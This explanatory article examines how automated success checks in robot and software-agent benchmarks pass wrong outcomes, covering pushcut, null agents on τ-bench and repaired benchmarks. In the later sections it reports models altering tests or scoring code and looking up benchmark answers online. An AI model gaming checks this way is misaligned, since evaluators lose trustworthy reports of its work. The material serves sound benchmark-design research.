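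Habitat still allowed sliding by default in 2025. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) found that five of six navigation methods turn it off in their published code. The exception was FGPrompt, a small network with a reported 92% success rate at finding the place shown in a photograph, close to the 94% of DEBiT, a much larger pretrained model. Monaci and colleagues retrained both designs under identical conditions. With sliding, FGPrompt's design succeeded in 83.6% of episodes and DEBiT's in 90.5%. When they trained and tested without sliding, the rates fell to 31.7% and 81.7%, widening the gap from 7 points to 50.

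The lost shortcut doesn't explain all of that drop. When Monaci and colleagues tested FGPrompt's design without sliding, the version trained with sliding scored 54.6%, while the version trained without it scored 31.7%. With further training, the version that had trained with sliding reached 65.7%. Their explanation is that a robot that can't slide keeps getting stuck early in training and rarely sees the goal, so it learns less about recognising it. Sliding may therefore be useful in training even though it makes test scores misleading.

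## Do agents learn to satisfy the predicate instead of doing the task?

A policy can pass a checker by accident if it attempts the task, falls short, and stops in a state that the checker accepts. Training makes this worse if it rewards such states until the policy learns to reach them. Accidental and learned false successes look the same in a log. But accidental ones tend to stay at the rate that the policy's imprecision produces, while learned ones become more common as training continues, so the score can rise while the share of episodes that fulfil the instruction falls.

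Re-scoring a finished policy, as Song and colleagues did, shows how often it passes wrongly but not whether training caused this. Testing that requires comparing the policy before and after it trained on the checker's verdicts, using the same starting scenes and a separate judge. Training another policy for equally long with a repaired checker would strengthen the comparison, because any training changes how a policy fails. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies language models that also process images, uses a "newly rewarded failure rate" to separate failures that training caused from weaknesses the original model already had. Kadian and colleagues' navigation experiment is a rough equivalent in robotics. Performance generally dropped more for models that had trained with wall-sliding than for the others once the simulator no longer allowed it.

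### Three routes from the predicate to the policy

The most direct route is reinforcement learning, in which a policy attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes the actions from better-scoring attempts more likely. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, use the simulator's verdict, 1 or 0, as the reward for every action in the episode. Their algorithm, a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares eight attempts at the same scene. The adjustment for attempt *i* is proportional to its advantage,

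Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If six attempts pass and two fail, each pass has an advantage of about 0.58 and each failure about −1.73. The formula does not depend on how an attempt passed.

Li and colleagues also encourage the policy to explore by leaving out the usual penalty for straying from the starting policy and making its choice of actions more random during training. This raised scores on LIBERO's longest tasks by about 15%. The same changes would help a policy find a loophole in the success predicate.

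*PolicyTrim* (2026) reports that all existing GRPO methods for vision-language-action models use this kind of pass-or-fail reward. It also reports that learning stalls once nearly every attempt in a group passes, because the rewards no longer differ. The same happens if all eight attempts in a group pass by the same loophole. Their advantages are zero, so the policy gets no signal to do the task properly. *PolicyTrim* adds a bonus for finishing in fewer steps. On a benchmark that ends the episode at the first accepted state, such a bonus could also favour whatever behaviour triggers the predicate soonest.

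The predicate can also shape a policy that never receives a reward, by filtering the demonstrations it imitates. MimicGen's generated trials follow the approach in the human demonstrations, so its filter is unlikely to introduce a new strategy, but it can let in accidents, such as an object that slips from the gripper and rolls into the accepted region. A filter can also discard valid demonstrations. For example, a checker that requires a shoe's toe to point left would remove every demonstration that leaves it pointing right, and the policy would learn this unstated requirement from the rest.

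The third route is selection. Researchers save copies of a policy during training, called checkpoints, and often report the one that scores best. Jiang and colleagues did this deliberately with a small model on LIBERO, which has no separate set of scenes for choosing a checkpoint. The best checkpoints averaged 97.6% and the final ones 95.1%, and the gap reached 4.4 points on one suite. Researchers select methods in a similar way, by building on whatever scores well. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on LIBERO.

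Jiang and colleagues looked for signs that this pressure had led to policies fitted to the tests. On LIBERO, new starting scenes from the same generator changed the scores of three policies by less than one point. The official CALVIN test puts the blocks in fixed positions. When they moved the blocks within the range used in training, X-VLA completed an average of 3.14 of the five chained subtasks instead of 4.17. They note that later policies lost more, but those policies also had higher original scores. As a share of their original scores, the three policies tested lost 25%, 23% and 21%, so the trend is slight.

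Neither test could reveal a policy that was selected because it exploited a loophole in a success predicate. Both tests kept the predicates unchanged, so the loophole would work just as well in a new scene.

### Pushing against grasping

Suppose the instruction is "stand the can next to the pot", and the checker tests only the can's position. A policy has two ways of moving the can. Pushing it passes the check in 90% of episodes, but the can often tips over and ends up standing in only 30%. Grasping it passes in 70%, and the can is standing every time.

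With a success-only reward, pushing earns an average of 0.9 per episode and grasping earns 0.7, so the reward favours pushing. If the policy pushes in a share *p* of episodes, its score is 70 + 20*p* percent and its true success rate is 70 − 40*p* percent. Pushing more often therefore lowers the true success rate by twice as much as it raises the score.

How far the policy shifts depends on the route. In a simple model of training, the policy makes many attempts, the checker discards the ones that fail its test, and the policy learns to reproduce the mix that remains. Each round multiplies the odds of pushing by 9/7. The table starts with a policy that pushes in 10% of episodes. Its last column shows the same training with a repaired checker that also tests whether the can is standing.

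| Rounds | Episodes with pushing (%) | Score (%) | True success (%) | True success if trained with repaired checker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 68.2 |
| 10 | 57.8 | 81.6 | 46.9 | 70.0 |
| 20 | 94.4 | 88.9 | 32.2 | 70.0 |

Filtering a set of demonstrations once is a single round of selection, and it does little harm here. Out of 1,000 trials, it keeps 90 pushes and 630 grasps, and the can has fallen over in 60 of those 720 trials, or about 8%. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection many times, so a small preference for pushing can grow until it dominates the policy. If a policy that always pushes already exists, one comparison is usually enough to select it. Over 50 episodes each, it would have a more than 99% chance of outscoring a policy that always grasps.

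Repairing the checker immediately lowers the pushing policy's score from 90% to 30% and leaves the grasping policy's at 70%, so the grasping policy now ranks higher. But re-scoring doesn't change how either policy behaves. If training resumes after round 20 with the repaired checker, each round multiplies the odds of pushing by 3/7, and after five rounds the policy pushes in about 20% of episodes. The policy can recover this way only if it still grasps in some attempts. If it has stopped grasping altogether, further training can only make it better at pushing cans without tipping them.

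Skalse and colleagues gave a general definition of this situation in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. They proved that when all policies are allowed, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward or one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any imperfect checker is therefore hackable in principle, though the theorem doesn't show that a training algorithm will find the harmful switch.

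### A can that the robot pushed

The flipped Lego block, which Popov and colleagues reported in 2017, is the classic case of a simulated arm earning reward without doing the intended task. The reward was graded, so tilting the block even slightly could earn something. A pass-or-fail reward gives no partial credit, so the policy has to reach an accepted state by chance before training can reinforce the actions that led there.

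Li and colleagues trained a version of the model OpenVLA-OFT to imitate 1,000 demonstrations of each RoboTwin task, then continued with reinforcement learning using a pass-or-fail reward. In every demonstration of "move can pot", the robot grasps the can, lifts it and sets it down beside the pot. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can there instead. It also learned to push in the "place a2b" tasks, where the goal is to place one object to the left or right of another. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut", short for a push-driven shortcut.

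They regard it as a discovery. They argue that imitation can only repeat the demonstrated motion, whereas a reward for the outcome lets the policy find something more efficient. They compare it to the "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1, a language model that developed new reasoning habits during reinforcement learning. They think the discovery was possible because grasping and pushing earned the same reward.

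The same equal reward could also be a loophole, depending on how the instruction is worded. An earlier version of the paper, *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), gives the objective as transporting the can to a position next to the pot, and a push does that. Baidu's *Robotwin 2.0 快速实践*, a quick-start guide that lists the benchmark's task descriptions, has "pick up the can and move it to beside the pot". Under that wording, a push that passes without the can being lifted is a false success. The description for "place a2b right" starts with "place" but then includes an instruction to grasp the object.

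The policy may not have received those descriptions. They include programming advice, such as adding 0.13 to a coordinate, which suggests they were written for someone coding the task. RoboTwin also varies the wording of its instructions, so the same push might fulfil its instruction in one episode and violate it in another.

A person who only wants the can beside the pot would probably accept a push. But the score would mislead someone who uses it to judge whether the robot can grasp cans, or who expects the robot to cope with an obstacle between the can and the pot. Pushcut shows that training on a success bit can lead a policy to behaviour that the checker accepts but no demonstration contains. The checker's verdicts can't show whether any of that behaviour was false success.

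Neither version of the paper reports how often the policy pushed, so the effect on the scores is also unknown. The 2025 version does give results for policies that started from different numbers of demonstrations:

| Task | Gain from reinforcement learning after 100 demonstrations (points) | After 1,000 demonstrations (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Move can pot | 42.2 | 33.1 |
| Place a2b right | 19.4 | 8.8 |
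| Place a2b left | 17.2 | 7.8 |
| Place phone stand | 8.7 | 22.5 |
| Pick dual bottles | 3.1 | 38.6 |

After 100 demonstrations, the three tasks with reported pushing gained the most, as one would expect if pushing were an easy way to earn the reward. But after 1,000, two of the three gained the least, so the pattern doesn't establish that pushing produced the gains.

With no demonstrations, the policy scored zero on all five tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues found that gains were negligible when the starting success rate was below about 5%. This suggests the training mostly amplifies behaviour that already occurs occasionally. The push probably began as an accident, perhaps a failed grasp that nudged the can into the accepted region.

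Reinforcement learning can also teach a policy a checker's requirements without producing any false successes. Song and colleagues found that RoboTwin's "pick dual bottles" checker requires the bottles to be at the centre of the table, although the prompted task is only to pick them up. A policy rewarded by the checker's verdict can learn to hold them there. Its score then rises because it avoids false rejections, and it may look better than an equally capable policy that followed the prompt. Some of the 38.6-point gain on that task could have come from this, although the demonstrations also show the robot moving the bottles to their targets.

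### Direct measurements with learned rewards

The clearest recent measurements of exploitation come from policies rewarded by a model that judges camera images. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy entirely on rewards from a vision-language model, on tasks that include assembling a nut. It reports that the model often gave credit before the task was complete. The policy earned more and more of this reward during training but never reached true success.

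*SOLE-R1* (2026) compares the success a reward model perceives with true success to distinguish two ways training can fail. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the policy has exploited the reward. If both are low, the reward was too weak or noisy to learn from. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, training failed mainly through exploitation. One recurring mistake was giving moderate credit when an object was close to its target or lined up with it but the task was unfinished. With SOLE-R1's own purpose-built reward model, failures more often came from a weak signal.

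These results show that robot policies readily learn to exploit a faulty success detector when training allows it. They don't measure how often this happens with coded checkers, which make different mistakes. The nut-assembly experiment used the simulator's reward as the ground truth. When a policy is trained on that reward, detecting exploitation requires another standard, such as human judgement or a repaired checker.

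### A high LIBERO score without reading the instruction

A policy can also satisfy the predicate without understanding the instruction. To test how far this goes, Jiang and colleagues built a 90-million-parameter model that can't read text. It combines an image encoder with a small network that outputs the robot's actions. In place of the instruction, it looks up a learned list of numbers for each task. The lists start out random, so they carry no information about the instruction's wording.

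| LIBERO suite | Model without language (%) | OpenVLA, 7 billion parameters (%) | Best reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0 | 84.7 | 99.8 |
| Object | 100.0 | 88.4 | 100.0 |
| Goal | 98.8 | 79.2 | 99.5 |
| Long | 92.4 | 53.7 | 98.8 |

None of the policies behind the best reported results were trained with reinforcement learning. The small model learned only by imitation, so it never received the predicate as a reward, although Jiang and colleagues used the scores to choose its checkpoints.

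On LIBERO-Goal, the image-only model in *LangForce* usually failed because nothing told it which task to do. The task number supplies that information, so the 98.8% means that a policy can score that high without connecting words to objects or actions, not that the task can be guessed from the picture. Jiang and colleagues also tuned a separate model for each suite, which is common on LIBERO but easier than training one model for all 40 tasks.

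The shortcut doesn't work on every benchmark. The model scored about 60% on RoboTwin 2.0, where the best reported result was about 96%, and 18.8% on RoboCasa, where the best was 79.2%. It scored zero on SimplerEnv, which recreates real robot set-ups in simulation. SimplerEnv's instructions don't come from a small fixed list, so Jiang and colleagues gave the model an encoded version of the text.

These LIBERO successes may all be genuine. A robot that puts the right bowl on the plate has done what was asked, even if it couldn't read the instruction. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that a high score shows an ability to follow language. Jiang and colleagues add that a high-scoring policy may still have that ability.

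In LIBERO-Object, one of LIBERO's suites, a policy could use an even simpler shortcut: memorising where to reach for each task instead of finding the object in the image. *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, by Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, reports that the task files allow the target to start anywhere in a 5 cm square, but that its position varies by at most 1.9 cm in the saved starting scenes. In six of the ten tasks, it always starts at the same point.

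Allada and colleagues tested this on one task, picking up a can of alphabet soup. Their hand-written controller looked up the average position for the task and used neither camera images nor the instruction. It succeeded in 25 of 30 episodes. When they spread the can's starting positions over the whole square, it succeeded in 10. When told where the can was, the same controller succeeded in all 30 new scenes, so the new positions weren't too hard to reach. The experiment shows that memorising positions can work, but Allada and colleagues say they haven't shown that any trained policy does it. Varying the starting positions would remove this shortcut, but repairing the predicate wouldn't.

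### False successes without a reward for them

Many of the false successes that Song and colleagues found came from policies trained by imitation, including π0.5 and X-VLA, which sometimes stop above the bell they are meant to press. Imprecision is enough to explain these errors, and reward-seeking is a poor explanation because the policies were never rewarded for passing the checker.

Suppose a policy aims its gripper at the surface of a button, but the height where it stops varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The checker accepts any height up to 2 cm above the surface. The gripper stops short in half of the episodes, and nearly all of those pass, so about 48% of all episodes are false successes even though nothing encouraged the policy to stop early.

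Training on this faulty checker could even help. The checker fails only episodes in which the gripper stops more than 2 cm above the button, so the reward favours aiming lower. If the policy learns to aim 1 cm below the surface, it presses the button in 84% of episodes instead of 50%, and false successes fall to about 16%. Unlike in the can example, the reward moves the policy towards the task, because the accepted states that are easiest to reach reliably are also the correct ones. The size of a checker's error therefore doesn't determine whether training on that checker makes the policy better or worse at the task.

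Tests on a physical robot support the view that training on the success bit can teach real skill. Li and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran each 50 times per task on real arms:

| Task on the real robot | Imitation only (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 38 | 70 |
| Place empty cup | 2 | 10 |
| Pick bottle | 0 | 14 |
| Click bell | 30 | 60 |

Success on "click bell" doubled, even though its simulated checker accepts a gripper that hasn't reached the bell. The gains on all but the cup task are larger than chance would easily explain. But Li and colleagues didn't report pushing in any of the four tasks, so the results don't show how well pushcut works on a real table.

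The predicate can also influence a policy trained by imitation. RoboTwin's scripted expert has to pass the checker, so a policy that copies its demonstrations can pick up biases in what the checker accepts. Researchers may also choose checkpoints by their scores. But these influences are weaker than a reward that reinforces every pass, and they can't explain a motion that appears in neither the demonstrations nor the policy's own mistakes.

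Wan and colleagues identify three ways researchers validate a robot verifier: its agreement with human labels, the performance of a policy trained on it, and its behaviour under reward hacking. The trained policy's performance is weak evidence about exploitation if the same checker measures it. For SimpleVLA-RL, a more informative experiment would be to run the policy before and after reinforcement learning on the same RoboTwin scenes and score both with Song and colleagues' repaired checkers. An increase in false successes would be evidence that the policy had learned to produce them during training. Training a third policy on the repaired checkers' verdicts would show how much of the increase came from the original checker's faults.

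## How do success checks fail in simulated web, desktop and customer-service tasks?

Software tasks don't require a physics simulation. When an agent (here, a language model that can click, type or call functions) edits a spreadsheet or cancels an order, the file or database holds exactly what the agent put there. Checkers can read that state without measurement error and rarely need a tolerance. They return wrong verdicts because it is hard to decide which states count as success. For some tasks, the right final state is the same as the starting state. Others have several right final states, but the checker accepts only one.

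### What each suite reads

| Suite | Tasks | What the checker reads | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812, on copies of websites such as a shop and a forum | The agent's answer, the final page's address, the content of chosen pages | Each matches the expected text, address or content |
| OSWorld | 361, on a Linux desktop | Files, settings and web pages, chosen by a script for each task | The script's comparison passes |
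| AndroidWorld | 116, in 20 phone apps | The apps' databases, files and the phone's settings | The expected entries or settings are present |
| τ-bench | 165 customer-service conversations, 50 airline and 115 retail | The whole final database, the agent's replies | The database equals a reference copy, and the replies contain any required text |
| AppWorld | 750, across nine everyday apps | Differences between the databases before and after | The required changes are there and unwanted ones are not |

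An OSWorld script checks only what its writer thought to include, and even those checks can be too loose. Epoch AI, a research institute that reviewed every OSWorld task, describes one in which a user finds a spreadsheet's cells too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The spreadsheet opens at 260%, and the checker passes any lower zoom level, including an unreadable 10%. The checker for a car-hire task is too strict. The instruction gives only the dates, but the checker also requires the times to be set to 12 p.m.

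τ-bench compares the whole database, so an unwanted change anywhere in it causes a failure. The drawback is that a perfectly good result also fails if it differs from the reference in a field that doesn't matter. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found this fault in BFCL v4, which tests whether models call software functions correctly. Experts disagreed with 40 of its 200 verdicts. Some of the errors came from comparing entire objects when only a few fields were relevant, and others from differences in punctuation.

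AppWorld runs separate tests on what the agent changed. If the task is to pay a roommate back, one test can check that the payment was made and another that the agent paid nobody else. *Agent-Diff* (2026) similarly scores 224 tasks in business software by the difference between two states. AndroidWorld randomises names, dates and other details when it sets up each run, so an agent can't pass by reproducing one memorised final state.

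### Passing by doing nothing

Suppose a customer asks an airline's support agent to move a basic economy booking from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent has received the airline's policy, which forbids changes to basic economy tickets. The agent should look up the booking, see the fare type and decline.

To score a τ-bench task, the benchmark applies a list of reference actions to a fresh copy of the starting database, D₀. This produces the reference database, D\*. With D_T for the database at the end of the agent's conversation, the rule is

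success = 1 if D_T = D\* and the replies contain every required piece of text, otherwise 0.

Here the correct response is to refuse, so no reference action changes anything and D\* = D₀. If the task doesn't require any text either, the rule reduces to D_T = D₀. Four invented conversations give these verdicts:

| What the agent does | Database at the end | Verdict | Did it do the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
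| Looks up the booking, explains the rule and declines | Unchanged | Success | Yes |
| Returns an empty reply | Unchanged | Success | No |
| Tells the customer that the flight is changed, but changes nothing | Unchanged | Success | No |
| Changes the flight | New flight | Failure | No |

The check catches an agent that gives in to the customer, but it passes both an agent that refuses and one that says nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that returns only empty responses, and it passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%). An agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, scored 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks have this flaw.

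An agent that acts can score lower than one that does nothing, because it can fail no-change tasks by making a change. If an agent passes a share *a* of the no-change tasks and a share *b* of the others, its airline score is 0.38*a* + 0.62*b*, while the null agent's is 0.38. An agent that passes half of the no-change tasks must therefore complete about 31% of the others to match the null agent.

The 38% is an upper limit on how far this flaw can inflate a real agent's score, because a real agent earns some of those passes by properly declining. Reporting *a* and *b* separately would make the problem visible without dropping any tasks. *ReIn* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors in conversation, took the simpler approach of keeping only tasks whose reference actions change the database and don't hand the customer to a human. That left 27 of the 50 airline tasks and 71 of the 115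 retail ones. The remaining set no longer tests whether an agent can decline a request.

OSWorld also has impossible tasks, about 8% of the total according to Epoch AI, but an agent gets credit for them only if it states that the task is infeasible. An agent that declared every task infeasible would therefore pass about 8% of the benchmark.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The null-agent test was part of a wider study. Zhu and colleagues started from 17 widely used agent benchmarks and earlier reports of faults, and compiled a list of yes-or-no checks that they call the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It is organised around two properties:

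- *Task validity*: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
- *Outcome validity*: a positive verdict truly indicates that the agent succeeded at the task.

A third part covers reporting, such as whether a benchmark publishes its code, gives statistical uncertainty and includes the score of a trivial agent. To pass the outcome checks, a benchmark that compares states must include every state a successful agent could reach in its reference, compare irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones, and set a target too complex to reach by a trivial change. τ-bench's no-change tasks fail the last requirement.

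The team applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Besides τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, these were SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer and KernelBench (programming), BIRD (database queries), Cybench (computer security), MLE-bench (machine-learning engineering) and GAIA (general questions). Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting.

Those counts sound worse than they are because they seem to include any benchmark that fails even one check. The project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, lists the percentage of applicable checks each benchmark passed, and exactly seven benchmarks score below 100 on each kind of validity. MLE-bench is among the seven for task validity, with a score of 90. WebArena scores 40 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity, OSWorld 80 and 66.7, and τ-bench 100 and 50. Despite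 τ-bench's score of 100 for task validity, the paper's introduction uses the null agent as its example of poor task validity. It seems a better example of poor outcome validity, since an agent that knows the ticketing rules can solve these tasks and the check is at fault.

The measured effects are more informative than the checklist scores if the reader knows whether each percentage is absolute or relative. Absolute effects are given in percentage points of the success rate, and relative effects as a share of the score.

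| Benchmark | Finding | Size | Absolute or relative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | A null agent passes | 38% | Absolute |
| τ-bench, airline | An agent that lists every possible answer passes | 40% | Absolute |
| WebArena | Lenient answer matching inflates scores | 5.2%, elsewhere 1.4–5.2% | Not stated |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Changed websites lower the score | 28% | Absolute |
| KernelBench | Narrow tests pass faulty programs | 31% | Absolute |
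| SWE-Lancer | An agent can pass without solving any task | 100% | Absolute |
| CVE-Bench | Repairs remove an overestimate | 33% | Absolute |

The study's headline that errors reach "up to 100%" is relative. A null agent deserves zero, so all of its score is error.

WebArena's overestimate has two causes. Its text matching often checks only whether the reply contains the right answer, so an agent can pass by listing that answer among irrelevant ones. For tasks whose right answer is "N/A", a language model judges the reply, and it accepted an empty one. For an agent that scores 40%, an absolute overestimate of 5.2% would mean a true rate of 34.8%, and a relative one would mean about 38%. The difference could easily exceed the gap between neighbouring agents on a leaderboard.

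Changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. Many of the checkers find information by its exact position in a page's code, so a redesign can make them fail even when the agent has done everything right. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered the section score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 points. The 13 tasks are 28% of the section, so that estimate assumes UI-TARS would have passed all of them. At a success rate of 40%, its later score on the repaired benchmark, the loss would be about 11 points. The effect on the overall OSWorld score would be smaller, since the 13 tasks make up less than 4% of the benchmark.

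CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications, was not among the ten, but some of the same researchers had built it and used the checklist to repair it. One checker looked for a delay command in the database's log, which doesn't show that the command ran. This was a proxy signal, like the commanded gripper opening in RoboTwin, and it inflated performance by 32.5%. Another checker recorded an attack whenever anything contacted a certain server, so agents could pass by contacting it directly instead of making the application do so. Fixing this lowered success rates by 10%. The overall figure of 33% appears to be the 32.5% rounded.

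### What the maintainers have repaired

OSWorld's developers spent more than 400 hours checking tasks before releasing the benchmark in April 2024. Fifteen months later, they had about 300 reported problems to fix, which took a team of around ten people roughly two months. Where possible, the team changed only the checkers. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) concludes that reliable rewards take more human effort than the team had imagined.

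Many of the fixes widened what the checkers accept. One task asks the agent to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. The repaired checker passes the document whether or not the agent also changed the spacing of the empty line. Another task was considered infeasible until agents found an extension that made it possible.

The best agent on the repaired version scored 60.76% in July 2025. By August 2026 the top score was 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, compared with roughly 72% for people on the original tasks. Most of that rise probably reflects better agents, but some may come from changes to the tasks. Epoch AI found that the maintainers had changed about another 10% of the instructions after the July 2025 release, and warned that correcting faulty tasks can look like progress. It also judged that about 10%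 of tasks still had serious errors. If all of those errors were false rejections, an agent that followed the instructions could not have scored much above 90%.

The same developers released a successor, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), in June 2026. Its 108 tasks are much longer and have an average of about 27 checkpoints each. The developers looked for both false successes and false rejections by writing tests, having two people complete every task, and studying several agents' attempts. In one of their examples, a user requests the shortest walking route, and a checker that examines only the waypoints would pass a driving route.

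Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, completed 20.6% of the new tasks. A later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.33%. These scores count a task only if every checkpoint passes, so they are sensitive to small errors in the checks. If each of 27 checkpoints independently rejected correct work 1% of the time, about 24% of perfect attempts would fail. The partial score, which averages over checkpoints, would drop by only one point. Claude Opus 5's partial score is 77.67%.

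The software company ServiceNow repaired WebArena. *WebArena Verified* describes how the company audited all 812 tasks and replaced substring matching with comparisons suited to the type of answer, such as a number or a date. When a task changes something on a site, the checker now verifies the site's underlying data. Agents must also return an explicit status code with their answer, which should stop an empty reply from passing as "N/A". ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation says that the new version doesn't use a model as a judge and that it includes a smaller set of 258 difficult tasks.

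Outside auditors found faults in 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). Nine had a reference answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The auditors measured pass^5, an estimate of how often an agent would succeed at the same task five times in a row. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average for 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

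Those averages imply that the agents scored only about 1.6% on the excluded half. Some of the rise may come from selection, because the search began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and dropping such tasks raises an average whether or not they are faulty. However, the auditors checked each task by hand, and *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had already identified many of the same problems. A Princeton leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, reports 24 tasks with known issues.

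The null agent behaves identically every time, so its pass^5 is also 38%, nearly double the average of the 13 agents on the original tasks. Wrong answer keys had lowered the scores of agents that did the work, and the null agent got full marks on the no-change tasks for doing nothing.

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released a corrected version called τ³-bench in March 2026. It contains more than 75 task fixes based on the work of Cuadron and colleagues, according to Sierra's *τ-Bench* documentation. The fixes remove wrong reference actions, clarify ambiguous instructions and correct impossible constraints. Sierra's announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, gives no scores from before and after the fixes. The correct final state in a corrected task can still be an unchanged database, so these fixes alone don't stop an agent that does nothing from passing. In October 2026, *Phantom Merge* (2026) used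 the τ³ tasks to examine agents that choose one item and describe another to the user. A database comparison can't detect that error if the agent chose the right item.

Vaghasiya and colleagues audited the retail tasks of the intermediate version, τ²-bench, by testing one model, Kimi-K2.6. Experts disagreed with 11 of 112 verdicts, eight of them false rejections and three false successes. Correcting them would raise the model's score by five tasks, or about 4.5 percentage points.

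In the audit's main example of a false rejection, a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent answers $708, the sum of the two remaining bookings, and the database is correct. The checker fails the agent because its reply doesn't contain "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. The audit lists this example under retail, but it evidently comes from the airline tasks, so the count for retail may be slightly off.

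Repairing tasks has raised scores on other benchmarks too. Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on command-line work, fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in May 2026. Most of the agents it re-tested improved, the best of them by 12.1%.

### Did the ranked agents use the loopholes?

Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, obtained high scores on eight agent benchmarks, most of them perfect, without solving the tasks. This is not evidence that any ranked agent used such exploits. The Berkeley team set out to break the benchmarks, and developers do not enter null agents, which take no actions, on leaderboards. Epoch AI noted that a model could find OSWorld's target files online, but knew of no case in which one had. These demonstrations show how much error a score could contain, and the actual error may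 be far smaller.

The objection is weaker for flaws that an agent can benefit from by accident. In one of the false successes that Vaghasiya and colleagues found, a customer asked to return two orders. Kimi-K2.6 transferred the customer to a human without processing either return, and passed because the expected database was unchanged. It had given up on the task rather than looked for a loophole, but the check did not distinguish this from a correct outcome. An agent that often gives up would gain more from this flaw than one that keeps trying, so the flaw can affect a ranking even if no agent is cheating.

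There is also direct evidence of exploitation on other kinds of task, including several cases collected in a late-2025 account by NIST, the US standards agency. The evaluation group METR had seen models alter tests or scoring code during programming evaluations. Scale AI, another evaluator, found models looking up benchmark answers online, and performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a site that hosts many of them. Finding out whether web and customer-service agents do the same requires checking their logs, because a success rate doesn't show how an agent passed. On τ-bench, for example, one could count how many of an agent's passes on no-change tasks came from conversations in which it never looked up the booking.

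Kirgis and colleagues argue that a shortcut should not count as a success, because a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where the shortcut may not be available. They are responding to what they call the "a win is a win" view, which holds that an agent that finds an unforeseen route has shown a capability of its own. NIST judges the validity of a measurement by whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. It adds that a loophole is unfair because it in effect penalises the models that follow the instructions most closely, since others get the same credit for less work.

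## Can a learned judge replace a hand-written check?

A person can usually tell from a video whether a cup ended up in a sink, without knowing the cup's coordinates. A learned judge is meant to do the same. It is typically a vision-language model that takes the instruction and frames from the episode as input, and outputs whether the robot carried out the instruction. Nobody has to write a rule for each task, and the judge needs only a camera, so it also works on real robots. Wan and colleagues point out that coded predicates generally don't, because they need exact object poses.

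Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, introduced the format of posing success detection as questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They trained the model Flamingo on episodes labelled by people, then split each episode into short clips for it to judge. For robot tasks, an episode counted as a success only if the model judged the first clip a failure and the last a success, which excludes scenes already solved at the start. The model worked better than purpose-built detectors on new instructions and new camera views.

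### How accurate are judges across different robots?

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. It kept each source's success labels. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and the rest came from staged mistakes or from altering the recording or its instruction.

Their measure is balanced accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that a detector accepts, specificity is the share of true failures that it rejects, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

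balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2.

A detector that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, whatever the mix of successes and failures, but its plain accuracy can be high if most episodes have the same outcome. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, has a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the episodes are failures. On a balanced sample from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

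The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, and Gemma-4-31B-it followed with 0.75. Even the best model makes enough errors to cut the measured gap between two policies almost in half. All five models trained to detect failures scored below the general models they were built from, though two of the differences were tiny. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

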